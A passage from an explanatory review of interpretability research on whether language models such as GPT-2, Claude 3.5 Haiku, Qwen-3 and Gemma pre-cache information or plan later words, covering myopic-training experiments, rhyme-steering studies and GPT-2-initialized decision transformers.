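$$\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}}\ell(\tilde\theta,\ldots,\tilde\theta)-\min_{\theta}\ell(\theta,\ldots,\theta)$$

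In practice, researchers estimate it by training one network each way and subtracting the losses.

A small gap means that a network can do almost as well without pre-caching. An ordinary network might still do a lot of it, losing accuracy on current tokens and gaining about as much on later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, the local myopia bonus of an ordinary network with weights $\theta^*$:

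$$\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i(\theta^*,\ldots,\theta^*)-\ell_i(\theta^*,\ldots,\theta^*,\theta)\right]$$

To estimate how much next-token accuracy GPT-2 gives up to prepare for later tokens, researchers froze an ordinarily trained network and trained a second one that read all its information about earlier positions from the first. Later positions read nothing from the second network, so it had no incentive to prepare for them. If the ordinary network were giving up much accuracy, the second should predict the next token noticeably better.

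### A task that needs preparation

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a task designed to require pre-caching. At each position $n$ the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It must output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n$$

The network only has to copy its current input when the switch is off, but it must output the sum of ten sines of earlier inputs when the switch is on.

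A two-layer transformer can do this easily if the first layer calculates $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position $n$, because attention in the second layer then only has to add up ten sines. But the sine at position $n$ is never part of the answer at position $n$, so myopic training does not reward calculating it there. Without stored sines, the second layer has to compute a complicated function of ten raw inputs at once.

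The table's second column gives the probability $(1-p)^{10}$ that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine. The losses are divided by $p$. A baseline that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

| $p$ | Chance that a sine is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
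| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary networks learned the task, while the myopic ones did little or no better than outputting zero. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even at $p=0.01$, where nine out of ten stored sines go unused.

Linear probes on the ordinary networks confirmed the method. After the first layer, a probe could read the sine of the current input but not those of earlier inputs. After the second layer, it could read both. The probe could not have calculated the sine itself, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship.

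### The result for GPT-2

For text, Wu and colleagues used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters by the current count. They trained each version from random weights on 4.6 million web passages, each cut to 64 tokens, from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. One additional version could not read earlier tokens.

| Version | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
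| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Second network reading the ordinary network's past | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12, so the ordinary network typically gives the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic one does. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary network's loss by far more, 2.05. The myopic network achieves 94% of that reduction using information that earlier positions computed for their own predictions.

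The local myopia bonus is 3.28 − 3.26 = 0.02, so the ordinary network loses very little current accuracy by preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

The small gap has the pattern that pre-caching would produce. On text from books, the myopic network was better than the ordinarily trained one at the start of a sequence, where it could use all its computation for the next token and there were few earlier tokens to draw on. It became worse than the ordinary one as the number of earlier tokens grew.

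The GPT-2 design allows more preparation for later tokens. Wu and colleagues also trained it to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The extra zeros carry no information but give the network more positions at which to work. With numbers padded to ten digits, the ordinary network multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, better than with less padding. The myopic network's accuracy fell from 39% with numbers padded to five digits to 5% with ten. Apparently, the ordinary network uses the extra positions to prepare its answer, while the extra zeros only make it harder for the myopic network to find the relevant digits. The amount of pre-caching thus depends on the data as well as the architecture, and short web passages seem to require little of it.

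### The gap in larger models

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They concluded that pre-caching matters more in larger models and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

Training the large models from scratch would have needed more data, so the researchers started from the published weights and trained one copy of each model ordinarily and another myopically, on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. Because the published weights came from ordinary training, the models might already have depended on pre-caching. Some of the measured gap could therefore exist because myopic training did not fully remove that dependence.

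Earlier experiments that janus describes avoid this problem, though they were informal and came with no figures. Researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, matching GPT-2's range of sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopia reduced performance minimally in the smallest model, and the reduction grew with size. The largest GPT-2 may therefore prepare for later tokens more than the smallest does. This trend is compatible with reports of planned rhymes in newer and larger models, such as those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

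### What networks prepare

A myopia gap shows that preparation helps, but it doesn't identify what the network prepares. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, developed a way to trace features to the training signals that produced them. For a feature at a given position, they separate the signal from the next token, the signal from later tokens whose predictions use this position, and a third signal that doesn't pass through the position. The third exists because every position uses the same weights, so if a feature is useful at one position, training can cause the network to compute it everywhere, even where it has no use. They call this circuit sharing.

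One of their toy tasks shows that a pre-cached feature can be very simple. The input starts with random tokens, and the network must then produce the token that most often followed "A" among them. It can mark every token that comes straight after an "A" and later count the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the random tokens, and myopic networks could not learn the task. Language models use similar circuits to continue repeated phrases. Some of GPT-2's myopia gap could therefore come from simple features like this mark, which don't represent a future word or event.

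Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny four-layer models with the GPT-2 design on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, but the two are not comparable because the data and networks differ and Rofin and colleagues block more of the gradient. Attention reads each earlier position through vectors called keys and values. Wu and colleagues still let errors at later positions train the weights that produce these vectors. Rofin and colleagues block that signal too, which handicaps their myopic networks more.

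In the story models, probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well after either kind of training, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. A feature that tracked a token's position in the original story did depend on pre-caching, and later tokens began to influence this feature only partway through training. Tracking position could help a model predict a story's ending, but it doesn't represent what any character wants.

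The same method helps explain why a network trained on random Othello games tracks squares that don't affect the next legal move. Rofin and colleagues found that pre-caching and circuit sharing both had a positive influence on the tracking of those squares, while next-move prediction had no clear influence.

To see whether pre-caching accounts for results like those in *Future Lens*, they turned to Gemma 2, a larger language model. They removed one feature at a time and compared the total change in later predictions with the change in the next one:

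$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $i$ is the position of the edit and $d_j$ measures how much the predicted probabilities for token $j$ change. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.1 and the later ones by 0.5 in total, $Q$ is 5. Features with a high $Q$, whose effects are mostly delayed, contributed less than others to a linear map that predicted tokens several places ahead. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of why future tokens can be decoded, at least over the short distances tested.

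### Plans that a small gap can miss

A plan can be a breadcrumb, because planning can help with the current prediction. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a network may have to work out the reply and the move after that, and myopic training would reward this calculation because all of it helps the current prediction. Leela's policy network, for example, represents future moves even though it takes a single board position as input and can't store results for a later one. The myopia gap measures preparation that doesn't help the current prediction, so a small gap doesn't rule out this other kind of look-ahead.

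An average can also hide a large effect on a few tokens. If a plan reduced the loss by 2 on one token in a hundred and had no effect on the others, the average loss would fall by only 0.02, a sixth of GPT-2's gap. That token might be the point where a character's intention determines what happens. Neither published estimate of the gap for text separates such tokens from the rest.

The experiment also covered only short passages. The released GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, so something near the start of a text can matter hundreds of words later. Because the myopic network fell further behind as the preceding text grew longer, longer passages might well produce a larger gap. Wu and colleagues also trained new networks, so their result describes what networks with GPT-2's design learn from web passages, rather than the particular weights that OpenAI released.

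How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed a model's activations into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes from before the output shared with those from later tokens. Models trained on next-token prediction retained information about distant tokens when the task required it, as in path-finding. When local syntax was enough, the shared information was concentrated near the next token. Training models to predict several tokens at once only modestly reduced their focus on nearby tokens.

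### Choosing "an" before the noun

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, studied a very small case of anticipation in the released GPT-2 weights. A writer who uses "an" has usually already chosen a next word that begins with a vowel sound, and they looked for the mechanism GPT-2 uses to choose between "a" and "an". They gave GPT-2 Large a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by an unfinished one about climbing an apple tree and picking something. The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", it switched to "a".

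Copying the activation of a single neuron in layer 31 from the apple run into the lemon run restored half of the difference between the scores for "an" and "a". The neuron acts as a switch for "an". The experiment does not show that GPT-2 had already represented "apple" as the upcoming word, because "apple" is in the prompt and the model could have learned to associate it directly with "an".

Miller and Neo could not find a suitable prompt for GPT-2 Small. Even GPT-2 Large made "an" its top prediction only 1,500 times in a dataset where the word occurred 12,000 times. A perfect predictor would also favour the more common "a" whenever the noun was uncertain, so the low count does not necessarily mean that the model anticipates poorly.

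Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied three sizes of GPT-2 and two Pythia models in a follow-up, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They found attention heads that activate such word neurons only in certain phrases. One head promotes the second "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". These heads recognize familiar contexts. A test for a goal-like representation in GPT-2 would require editing a variable that represents an outcome the text is heading towards, and neither study does this.

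### When a goal needs pre-caching

The same distinction applies to trajectory models, although no one appears to have published a myopia gap for one. In the coloured-squares environment, the agent's subgoal affects almost every move, so estimating it immediately helps a network predict them. Myopic training might therefore preserve much of the network's representation of the subgoal. MemoryDT's instruction, by contrast, does not affect the agent's moves until the far end of the corridor. Any processing of the instruction at the first step, beyond what the early moves need, would be pre-caching.

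A reviewer's wish to praise a product affects words throughout the review, while a character's secret intention may affect nothing until the last page. Researchers could train GPT-2 on stories that contain such secret intentions, with and without an incentive to prepare for later tokens, and compare the losses only where the intention affects the text. This would bring the myopia gap much closer to a measurement of goals.

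## Causal tests of planning in larger language models

Researchers have used rhyming couplets to test whether language models choose a word in advance and write towards it. Couplets suit this test because the second line has to make sense and end on a certain sound, and a writer who ignores the sound until the last word may find that nothing suitable fits. Most of the models tested are newer and larger than GPT-2, and the best tests change activations as well as decoding them.

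### Claude's rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers traced the choice of "rabbit" with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. At the line break, before the second line began, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped to produce the word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the last word.

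When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it could end the line with "green". This edit worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

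The edits changed more than the last word. The "rabbit" features also promoted comparison features, which lead to phrases such as "like a", and so helped produce the word "like" three words before the rhyme. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and wrote "a powerful habit".

Some of the new lines no longer rhymed. After a first line ending in "light", the model with the injected "green" feature wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". The injected features seem to set a word or idea for the line to end on, and the model writes towards it even when that breaks the rhyme.

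Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan. The researchers estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successes. The couplet is good evidence that Haiku can plan a line, but it gives little idea of how often the model does so.

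### Two conditions for a plan

Emmanuel Ameisen, who had worked on the Haiku study, and Michael Hanna turned its findings into a definition of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026). Under this definition, a model plans only if one internal representation meets two conditions. The first is **forward planning**, in which the representation of a word causes the model to produce that word at some point after the next token. The second is **backward planning**, in which the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

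Their example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may retrieve "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" probably doesn't influence that word and there is no backward planning.

The definition deliberately excludes results based only on decoding. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its later tokens are predictable, so a probe could decode many of them even if the model had planned none of them.

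Hanna and Ameisen tested five open Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with sentences in which a small word has to agree with a later one. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The rarer form in each task is the better test, because a model can get the common form right by defaulting to it.

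| Task | Common form | Rarer form | Results on the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article before a noun | a | an | Over 80% correct at 14 billion parameters; never chosen by the two smallest models |
| Verb before a number | are | is | All correct from 8 billion parameters |
| Spanish article | el | la | Improves with size but never exceeds 60% |

The small models could find the later word but did not use it in time to choose the correct verb. Given a prompt in which there were five dogs and four left, they wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

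### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen traced the choice of "an" in the 14-billion-parameter model with transcoders, one for each MLP layer. The prompt starts with a similar sentence about a biologist, which shows the model that an article and a profession should follow. The circuit then works in four steps:

1. The description of the job activates features for accounting and accountants at the word "is".
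2. These features activate others that promote the word "accountant" or its first letters, "acc".
3. The features for the planned word also activate features that promote the matching article.
4. The model writes "an", and "accountant" can follow.

To test the circuit, the researchers changed the strength of the features for the planned word. If $z$ lists the strengths of all the features in a layer and $z'$ is the edited list, the edit adds

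$$\Delta=W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$$

to the output of that layer's MLP, where each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that one feature writes. Suppose the "accountant" feature has a strength of 4. Setting it to 0 subtracts four times its vector, and multiplying it by five adds sixteen times its vector.

When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed to choose "an" where it should have, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, but boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither edit to the planning features had much effect on sentences that required "a". This fits the idea that "a" is the default and that the model needs the planned word mainly to override that default.

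The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often get "an" wrong, so these models evidently have most of the circuit. Far fewer planning features are active when they fail than when they succeed, so they fail at least partly because they don't activate the plan strongly enough. The two smallest models seldom have any such features active.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the vector for "accountant" happens to raise the score of "an" directly. They repeated the edits while holding the model's other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, and the effects became much weaker. In a further test, they added the planning features while the models were continuing children's stories. The planned noun often appeared, but "a" or "an" seldom came before it, so the features do not simply make an article more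 likely whenever they are active.

A model may also treat "an accountant" as one long word. Choosing the article would then involve no more planning than choosing the first syllable of a word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less plausible as a single word.

This plan extends only one word beyond the next word. GPT-2's small myopia gap doesn't rule it out, because the plan helps with the current prediction.

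### Couplets that rhyme without preparation

Couplets test planning over a longer span. Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics and asked each model for a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% including lines that matched only in the vowel.

In the larger models, the rhyming word was mostly selected near the end of the second line. Features for the sound of the rhyme were active at the end of the first line, but they had little effect on how the second line began. A few words before the end of the second line, other features detected that a line of verse was about to finish, and attention heads copied the sound from the first line. The model then output a word with that sound.

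To test whether the rhyme features influence what the model writes, the researchers suppressed them and strengthened the features for another sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, only a little less often than they normally rhyme. The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

But a changed line may not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original did. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both lines and had the model complete each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the words of the new line to lead to that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more easily from the new line. It did about equally well from both. In couplets, these models therefore meet the first condition for a plan but show little sign of meeting the second.

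In a few of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, however, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features to unrelated stories sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the steered stories contained the chosen word, remained coherent and had wording adapted to it.

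### Planning from one billion parameters?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3. They were more positive, concluding that implicit planning is universal and present in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

Their method needs no transcoder. They collected 85 lines for each of ten rhymes and averaged a model's activations at the end of the lines. To push a couplet from the "-ing" rhyme to the "-ight" rhyme, for instance, they added the vector

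$$s=1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{-ight}}-\bar h_{\text{-ing}})$$

to the residual stream at a single token. Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters, had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original one had without steering.

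However, a successful edit at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of a plan, because the edit may in effect make the model read the line as if it ended in a different word. A model that ignored the rhyme until the end of the second line and then looked back would respond in the same way.

Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the earlier words of the second line make its rhyme more likely. After a first line that ended in "brick", a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to finish what remained. If the model produces words in "-ick" more often than chance, the remaining words alone favour the rhyme. This happened in all the models, and steered lines led to their new rhymes about as well as ordinary lines led to theirs.

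The two tests measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict those for Qwen-3. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the second line's wording was the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, so the model already had a strong clue and the wording could add less. The wording could make the rhyme slightly more likely, enough to beat chance in the first test, without making a measurable difference in the second. Some of the effect could also come from subject matter. "Night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound, so a second line that stays on the subject of the first may lead to a rhyming word without any plan.

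The minimum model sizes are not comparable either, because Maar and colleagues count any reliable shift, while Hanna and Ameisen's figure of 14 billion parameters refers to consistent success on a rare article. When Maar and colleagues asked questions with noun answers, steering from "eye" to "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen also found parts of the circuit in models that usually failed. Both teams report that planning becomes stronger with model size, and Maar and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's.

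### Where models keep the rhyme

The studies differ more clearly on where the plan is. In Haiku, the edit worked only at the line break. Ma and Rui looked for the same pattern in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from those at the next token. Ma and Rui then replaced activations with those from a couplet whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme.

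| Model | Replacing activations at the rhyme word | Replacing activations at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model uses the rhyme information stored at the line break. About halfway through its layers, five attention heads copy the rhyme there from the last word of the first line, and later tokens depend on that copy. The other models also encode the rhyme at the line break, some only faintly, but take it from the original word when producing the rhyme. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a variable can be easy to decode in a place where the model doesn't use it.

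Even in Gemma-3, the experiment shows where the model gets its rhyme but not whether it prepares the line in advance. The figures come from only five pairs of prompts, which already included the first few words of the second line. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break in the same model and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so the unusual position does not seem to result from the choice of method.

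In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku edit in four small open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, the edit worked at only one position, but that position was almost always the token just before the rhyme, where a feature that promotes a word can act on the output directly. Random features also had most of their influence there, though it was much weaker. An edit that works at only one position is therefore not enough to show that a model planned the rhyme.

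At the line break, the same kind of edit usually made the injected word the first word of the new line without changing the rhyme. Jacopin had chosen features because they promote certain words, so the search could have missed features that represent a plan in another way. A final test, which used no features, replaced all activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on how widely the Haiku result applies, but does not dispute the result.

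### A stricter test, and planning in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which finished it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as a plan only if it promoted a specific later word and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed something in between and removed the later word. No feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the end, when cues from sound and meaning combined.

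Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised. A model that aimed at any word rhyming with "grab it", without choosing one, would also fail their test, though it might pass a test based on families of rhymes. So researchers disagree about rhyme partly because some define planning as choosing a word in advance and others define it as choosing a sound.

The same model, Gemma-2-2B, did appear to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item. This requires an extra argument that refers to item 1, because Python numbers items from 0. While the model was producing the comma before that argument, a feature for "1" was already active. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed. Of 60 tasks, the method classed 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. The model sometimes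 switched between planning and improvising within a single answer.

Another example is less convincing. The model used a formula for tetrahedral numbers, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the researchers traced its plan to write the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. This word apparently came before the description of what to find. A transformer can't use tokens it has yet to read, so the feature can hardly have represented a decision about the formula. Suppressing it could still have disrupted the answer for some other reason, so passing the test may not always mean the model had a plan.

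### Reading whole responses in advance

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, made the much broader claim that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. They trained small nonlinear probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. The probes predicted how long the response would be, how many steps a solution would take, which animal would appear in a story and which answer the model would choose after reasoning. They also predicted whether an answer would be correct and whether the model would take a factually correct position. The probes did better than chance on prompts from other datasets too, and performed better on larger models within the same family. Dong and colleagues considered these results strong evidence for their claim.

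Much of this could reflect what the prompt requires. Harder mathematics problems need more steps, so a probe that measures difficulty will predict the number of steps. It would be even stranger for a model to plan whether its answer is correct. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge will probably get a question wrong, and a probe may detect that lack.

The choice of an animal is a better candidate, because the prompt leaves it open. Hanna and Ameisen repeated that experiment, giving models the first sentence of a story and asking for a second that introduced an animal. Their probes worked about as well as the original ones on Llama-3, the only model used in both studies. They then copied the final prompt token's activations, in all layers, from one story into another. If those activations already encoded the choice of a fox, for example, the model should have introduced a fox in the other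 story. The expected animal appeared less than 10% of the time in every model, and in most cases the animal did not change.

The models could still have recorded the choice at earlier tokens, which the experiment did not change. Llama-3 also responded more than the other models. But the sentences suggest little preparation. One model introduced "a small, curious fox", but the same description would have suited a mouse, and there is no backward planning to find unless the wording depends on the animal.

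The order of events would be closer to a plan for a story. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 main events and marked whether each one changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of an event, linear probes could predict the kinds of change in later events better than a guess based on overall frequencies, for at least four events ahead.

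Jung and colleagues also trained predictors that were given only the story so far, converted into numbers by a separate model. The probes were clearly better than these predictors for the next event, but not for any later one. Any good representation of the text will carry some information about later events. For example, it will reflect that an unresolved quarrel makes a change in a relationship likely. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that, beyond the next event, the writing model has already determined anything a reader couldn't guess.

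They then added the probe's direction for relationships while the model OLMo was writing. At one strength, this raised the share of events that changed a relationship by 17 percentage points, and reversing the direction lowered it by 24. The same method did not control the share of these events in Gemma, where the probe worked about as well. The researchers applied the edit at every token, so the effect in OLMo could also come from a steady push towards a certain kind of content. They caution that the information their probes found need not come from a planning process.

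### Base models and further training

Most of these models were trained on more than next-token prediction. Companies usually train a base model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning. The further training makes it harder to attribute a plan to learning to predict text, but several of the studies compared the base and instruction-trained versions.

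| Behaviour | Base models | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing "an" in Qwen-3 (Hanna and Ameisen) | Slightly better from 1.7 billion parameters | Slightly worse |
| Choosing "is" in Qwen-3 (Hanna and Ameisen) | Poor at every size tested | All correct in larger models |
| Rhyming and preparing for the rhyme (Maar and colleagues) | Present but weaker | Stronger |
| Programming tasks that the instruction-trained model solves by planning (Nainani and colleagues) | 7 of 13 solved | 13 of 13 solved |
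| Predicting response length from the prompt (Dong and colleagues) | Weak correlation | Strong correlation |

The last two programming figures make further training look more helpful than it was, because the researchers included only tasks that the instruction-trained model could solve. Still, the base model solved all 11 tasks in which the trained model improvised, so it struggled mainly with tasks that involved planning. In the tetrahedral-number task, the base model seemed to prepare for two incompatible formulas at once. When the researchers suppressed a feature for the minus sign, which belonged to the wrong formula, the model gave the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that further training helps a model choose among plans that it had already learned to make in ordinary training.

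The results on choosing between "a" and "an" support the same conclusion. Web text teaches this skill directly, and the base models already have it. The verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction training emphasises. There is no comparable evidence for Haiku because Lindsey and colleagues studied only the commercial version, so it is unclear whether next-token training alone would have produced its more elaborate preparation for "rabbit".

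None of these studies tested GPT-2. Its largest version is between the two smallest Qwen-3 models in size, and both of those models always chose "a". However, GPT-2 Large can choose "an" when the prompt already contains the noun.

### In what sense a planned word is a goal

Haiku's "rabbit" feature comes close to a goal-like representation by the standard used for trajectory models. It encodes an outcome, the end of the line, and replacing it with "green" makes the model write different words that lead to a different ending. The edit also worked in many poems, much as a controller for "go to blue" works from many squares. The "accountant" feature in Qwen-3 passes a weaker version of this test, in which the model prepares for the outcome with only one word.

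But a planned word is much more limited than the aim of a person or an agent. The plan lasts for a line at most and ends once the model writes the word. The text also largely determines which word the model plans. Few good endings fit a prompt that asks for a couplet and a first line that ends in "grab it", and a different first line would need a different word. A model that predicts what poets write should prepare for rhymes because poets do, and it can plan "rabbit" without having any interest of its own in the subject. Nothing in these experiments connects one planned word to the next or to a purpose that persists across texts.

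Hanna and Ameisen note that the features they found seem simply to represent words and are not specific to planning. An "accountant" feature may be active because the model is about to write the word, or because the text has just mentioned an accountant. Whether the feature is part of a plan depends on when it is active and how it affects the words before the planned one. A list of the concepts active in a model would therefore not be enough to tell which of them the model was working towards.

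Haiku's couplet also hints at internal search, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active and "habit" could take over when "rabbit" was suppressed. But to show search, we would need evidence that the model compares the lines the two words would lead to. The strength of each word's features could equally depend just on how well the word fits the rhyme and the carrot in the first line.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest two reasons why longer plans are rare in the models they studied. First, planning backwards is hard to learn because each kind of preparation needs its own mechanism, and the one that chooses an article doesn't help with writing a couplet. Second, in next-token training, a model doesn't have to continue from its own mistakes. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from the wrong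 article, or from a line with no good continuation, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

Finding a more lasting goal would also require a different experiment. All the circuit tracing described here starts from a particular word and works back to its causes, but a hidden goal might never produce a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting instead from a direction in the model's activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion, and tracing its causes. They note that little work of this kind exists.

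## Studies that bring language models and control tasks together

A decision transformer normally starts from random weights, but its design is close enough to GPT-2's that it can start from the weights GPT-2 learned from text. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) tried this on four Atari games and on three simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward. They kept GPT-2's layers, attached new inputs for returns-to-go, observations and actions, and trained the whole network on recorded trajectories. They also trained ChibiT, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. Like the decision transformer for the robot tasks, ChibiT has three layers and one attention head.

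Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Across nine robot datasets, the model initialized from GPT-2 averaged 80.1, ChibiT 78.3, and the ordinary decision transformer 74.7. The model initialized from ImageGPT, a relative of GPT-2 trained to predict pixels, averaged 3.7. ChibiT trained in 36 to 48 minutes, compared with about three hours for the ordinary decision transformer, but the slower figure came from other researchers' code, so software may account for some of the gap. The Atari gains are less certain. In Breakout, the GPT-2 model scored 287.8 and the ordinary decision transformer 267.5, but the GPT-2 model's scores varied by 78.5 across three training runs.

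In one robot task, the last layer of the GPT-2 version attended mainly to the first returns-to-go in the sequence. Reid and colleagues suggest that goal conditioning may therefore be stronger in GPT-2. But the network could attend heavily to the return-to-go without representing any outcome beyond that number.

### What GPT-2's weights contribute

In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) compared the internals of networks that started from text-trained, image-trained and random weights. The text-trained network, GPT-2, and the randomly initialized one had the same architecture, so they didn't differ in size. Fine-tuning on trajectories changed GPT-2's activations a great deal but its weights fairly little. Afterward, its layers held less information about the observations and actions than the randomly initialized network's layers did, so its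 success didn't come from encoding the new data more fully.

Takagi then trained both networks with only the current time step as input, where they had previously seen 20.

| Task | GPT-2 start, 20 steps | Random start, 20 steps | GPT-2 start, one step | Random start, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 67.7 | 83.7 | −0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.4 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| Walker2d | 71.2 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

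The GPT-2 version learned faster without context in all three tasks, but its final score was much better only in Hopper. Putting just one of GPT-2's twelve blocks into the random network sped up learning in Hopper, unless it was the second block. In the other blocks, the typical attention distance hardly changed from what GPT-2 had learned on text. Takagi concludes that GPT-2 probably starts with a way of using context that it learned from text, though these analyses used only one random seed.

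These results are not evidence that goals transferred from text. Each robot task always rewards the same behaviour, so a network can imitate the recordings with the goal implicit in its weights. Neither study looked for a goal variable or tried to change one. A learned tendency to use context is a better explanation, but it doesn't easily account for the one-step result, because a network that sees only the current step has no earlier steps to use. The text-trained weights may be a better starting point for some other reason, though Takagi's measurements of the training signal suggested that both pretrained networks should be harder to train than the random one. ImageGPT's failure is only weak evidence that text has something images lack, because a limit on the size of weight updates may have hampered its training.

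### A language model in a gridworld

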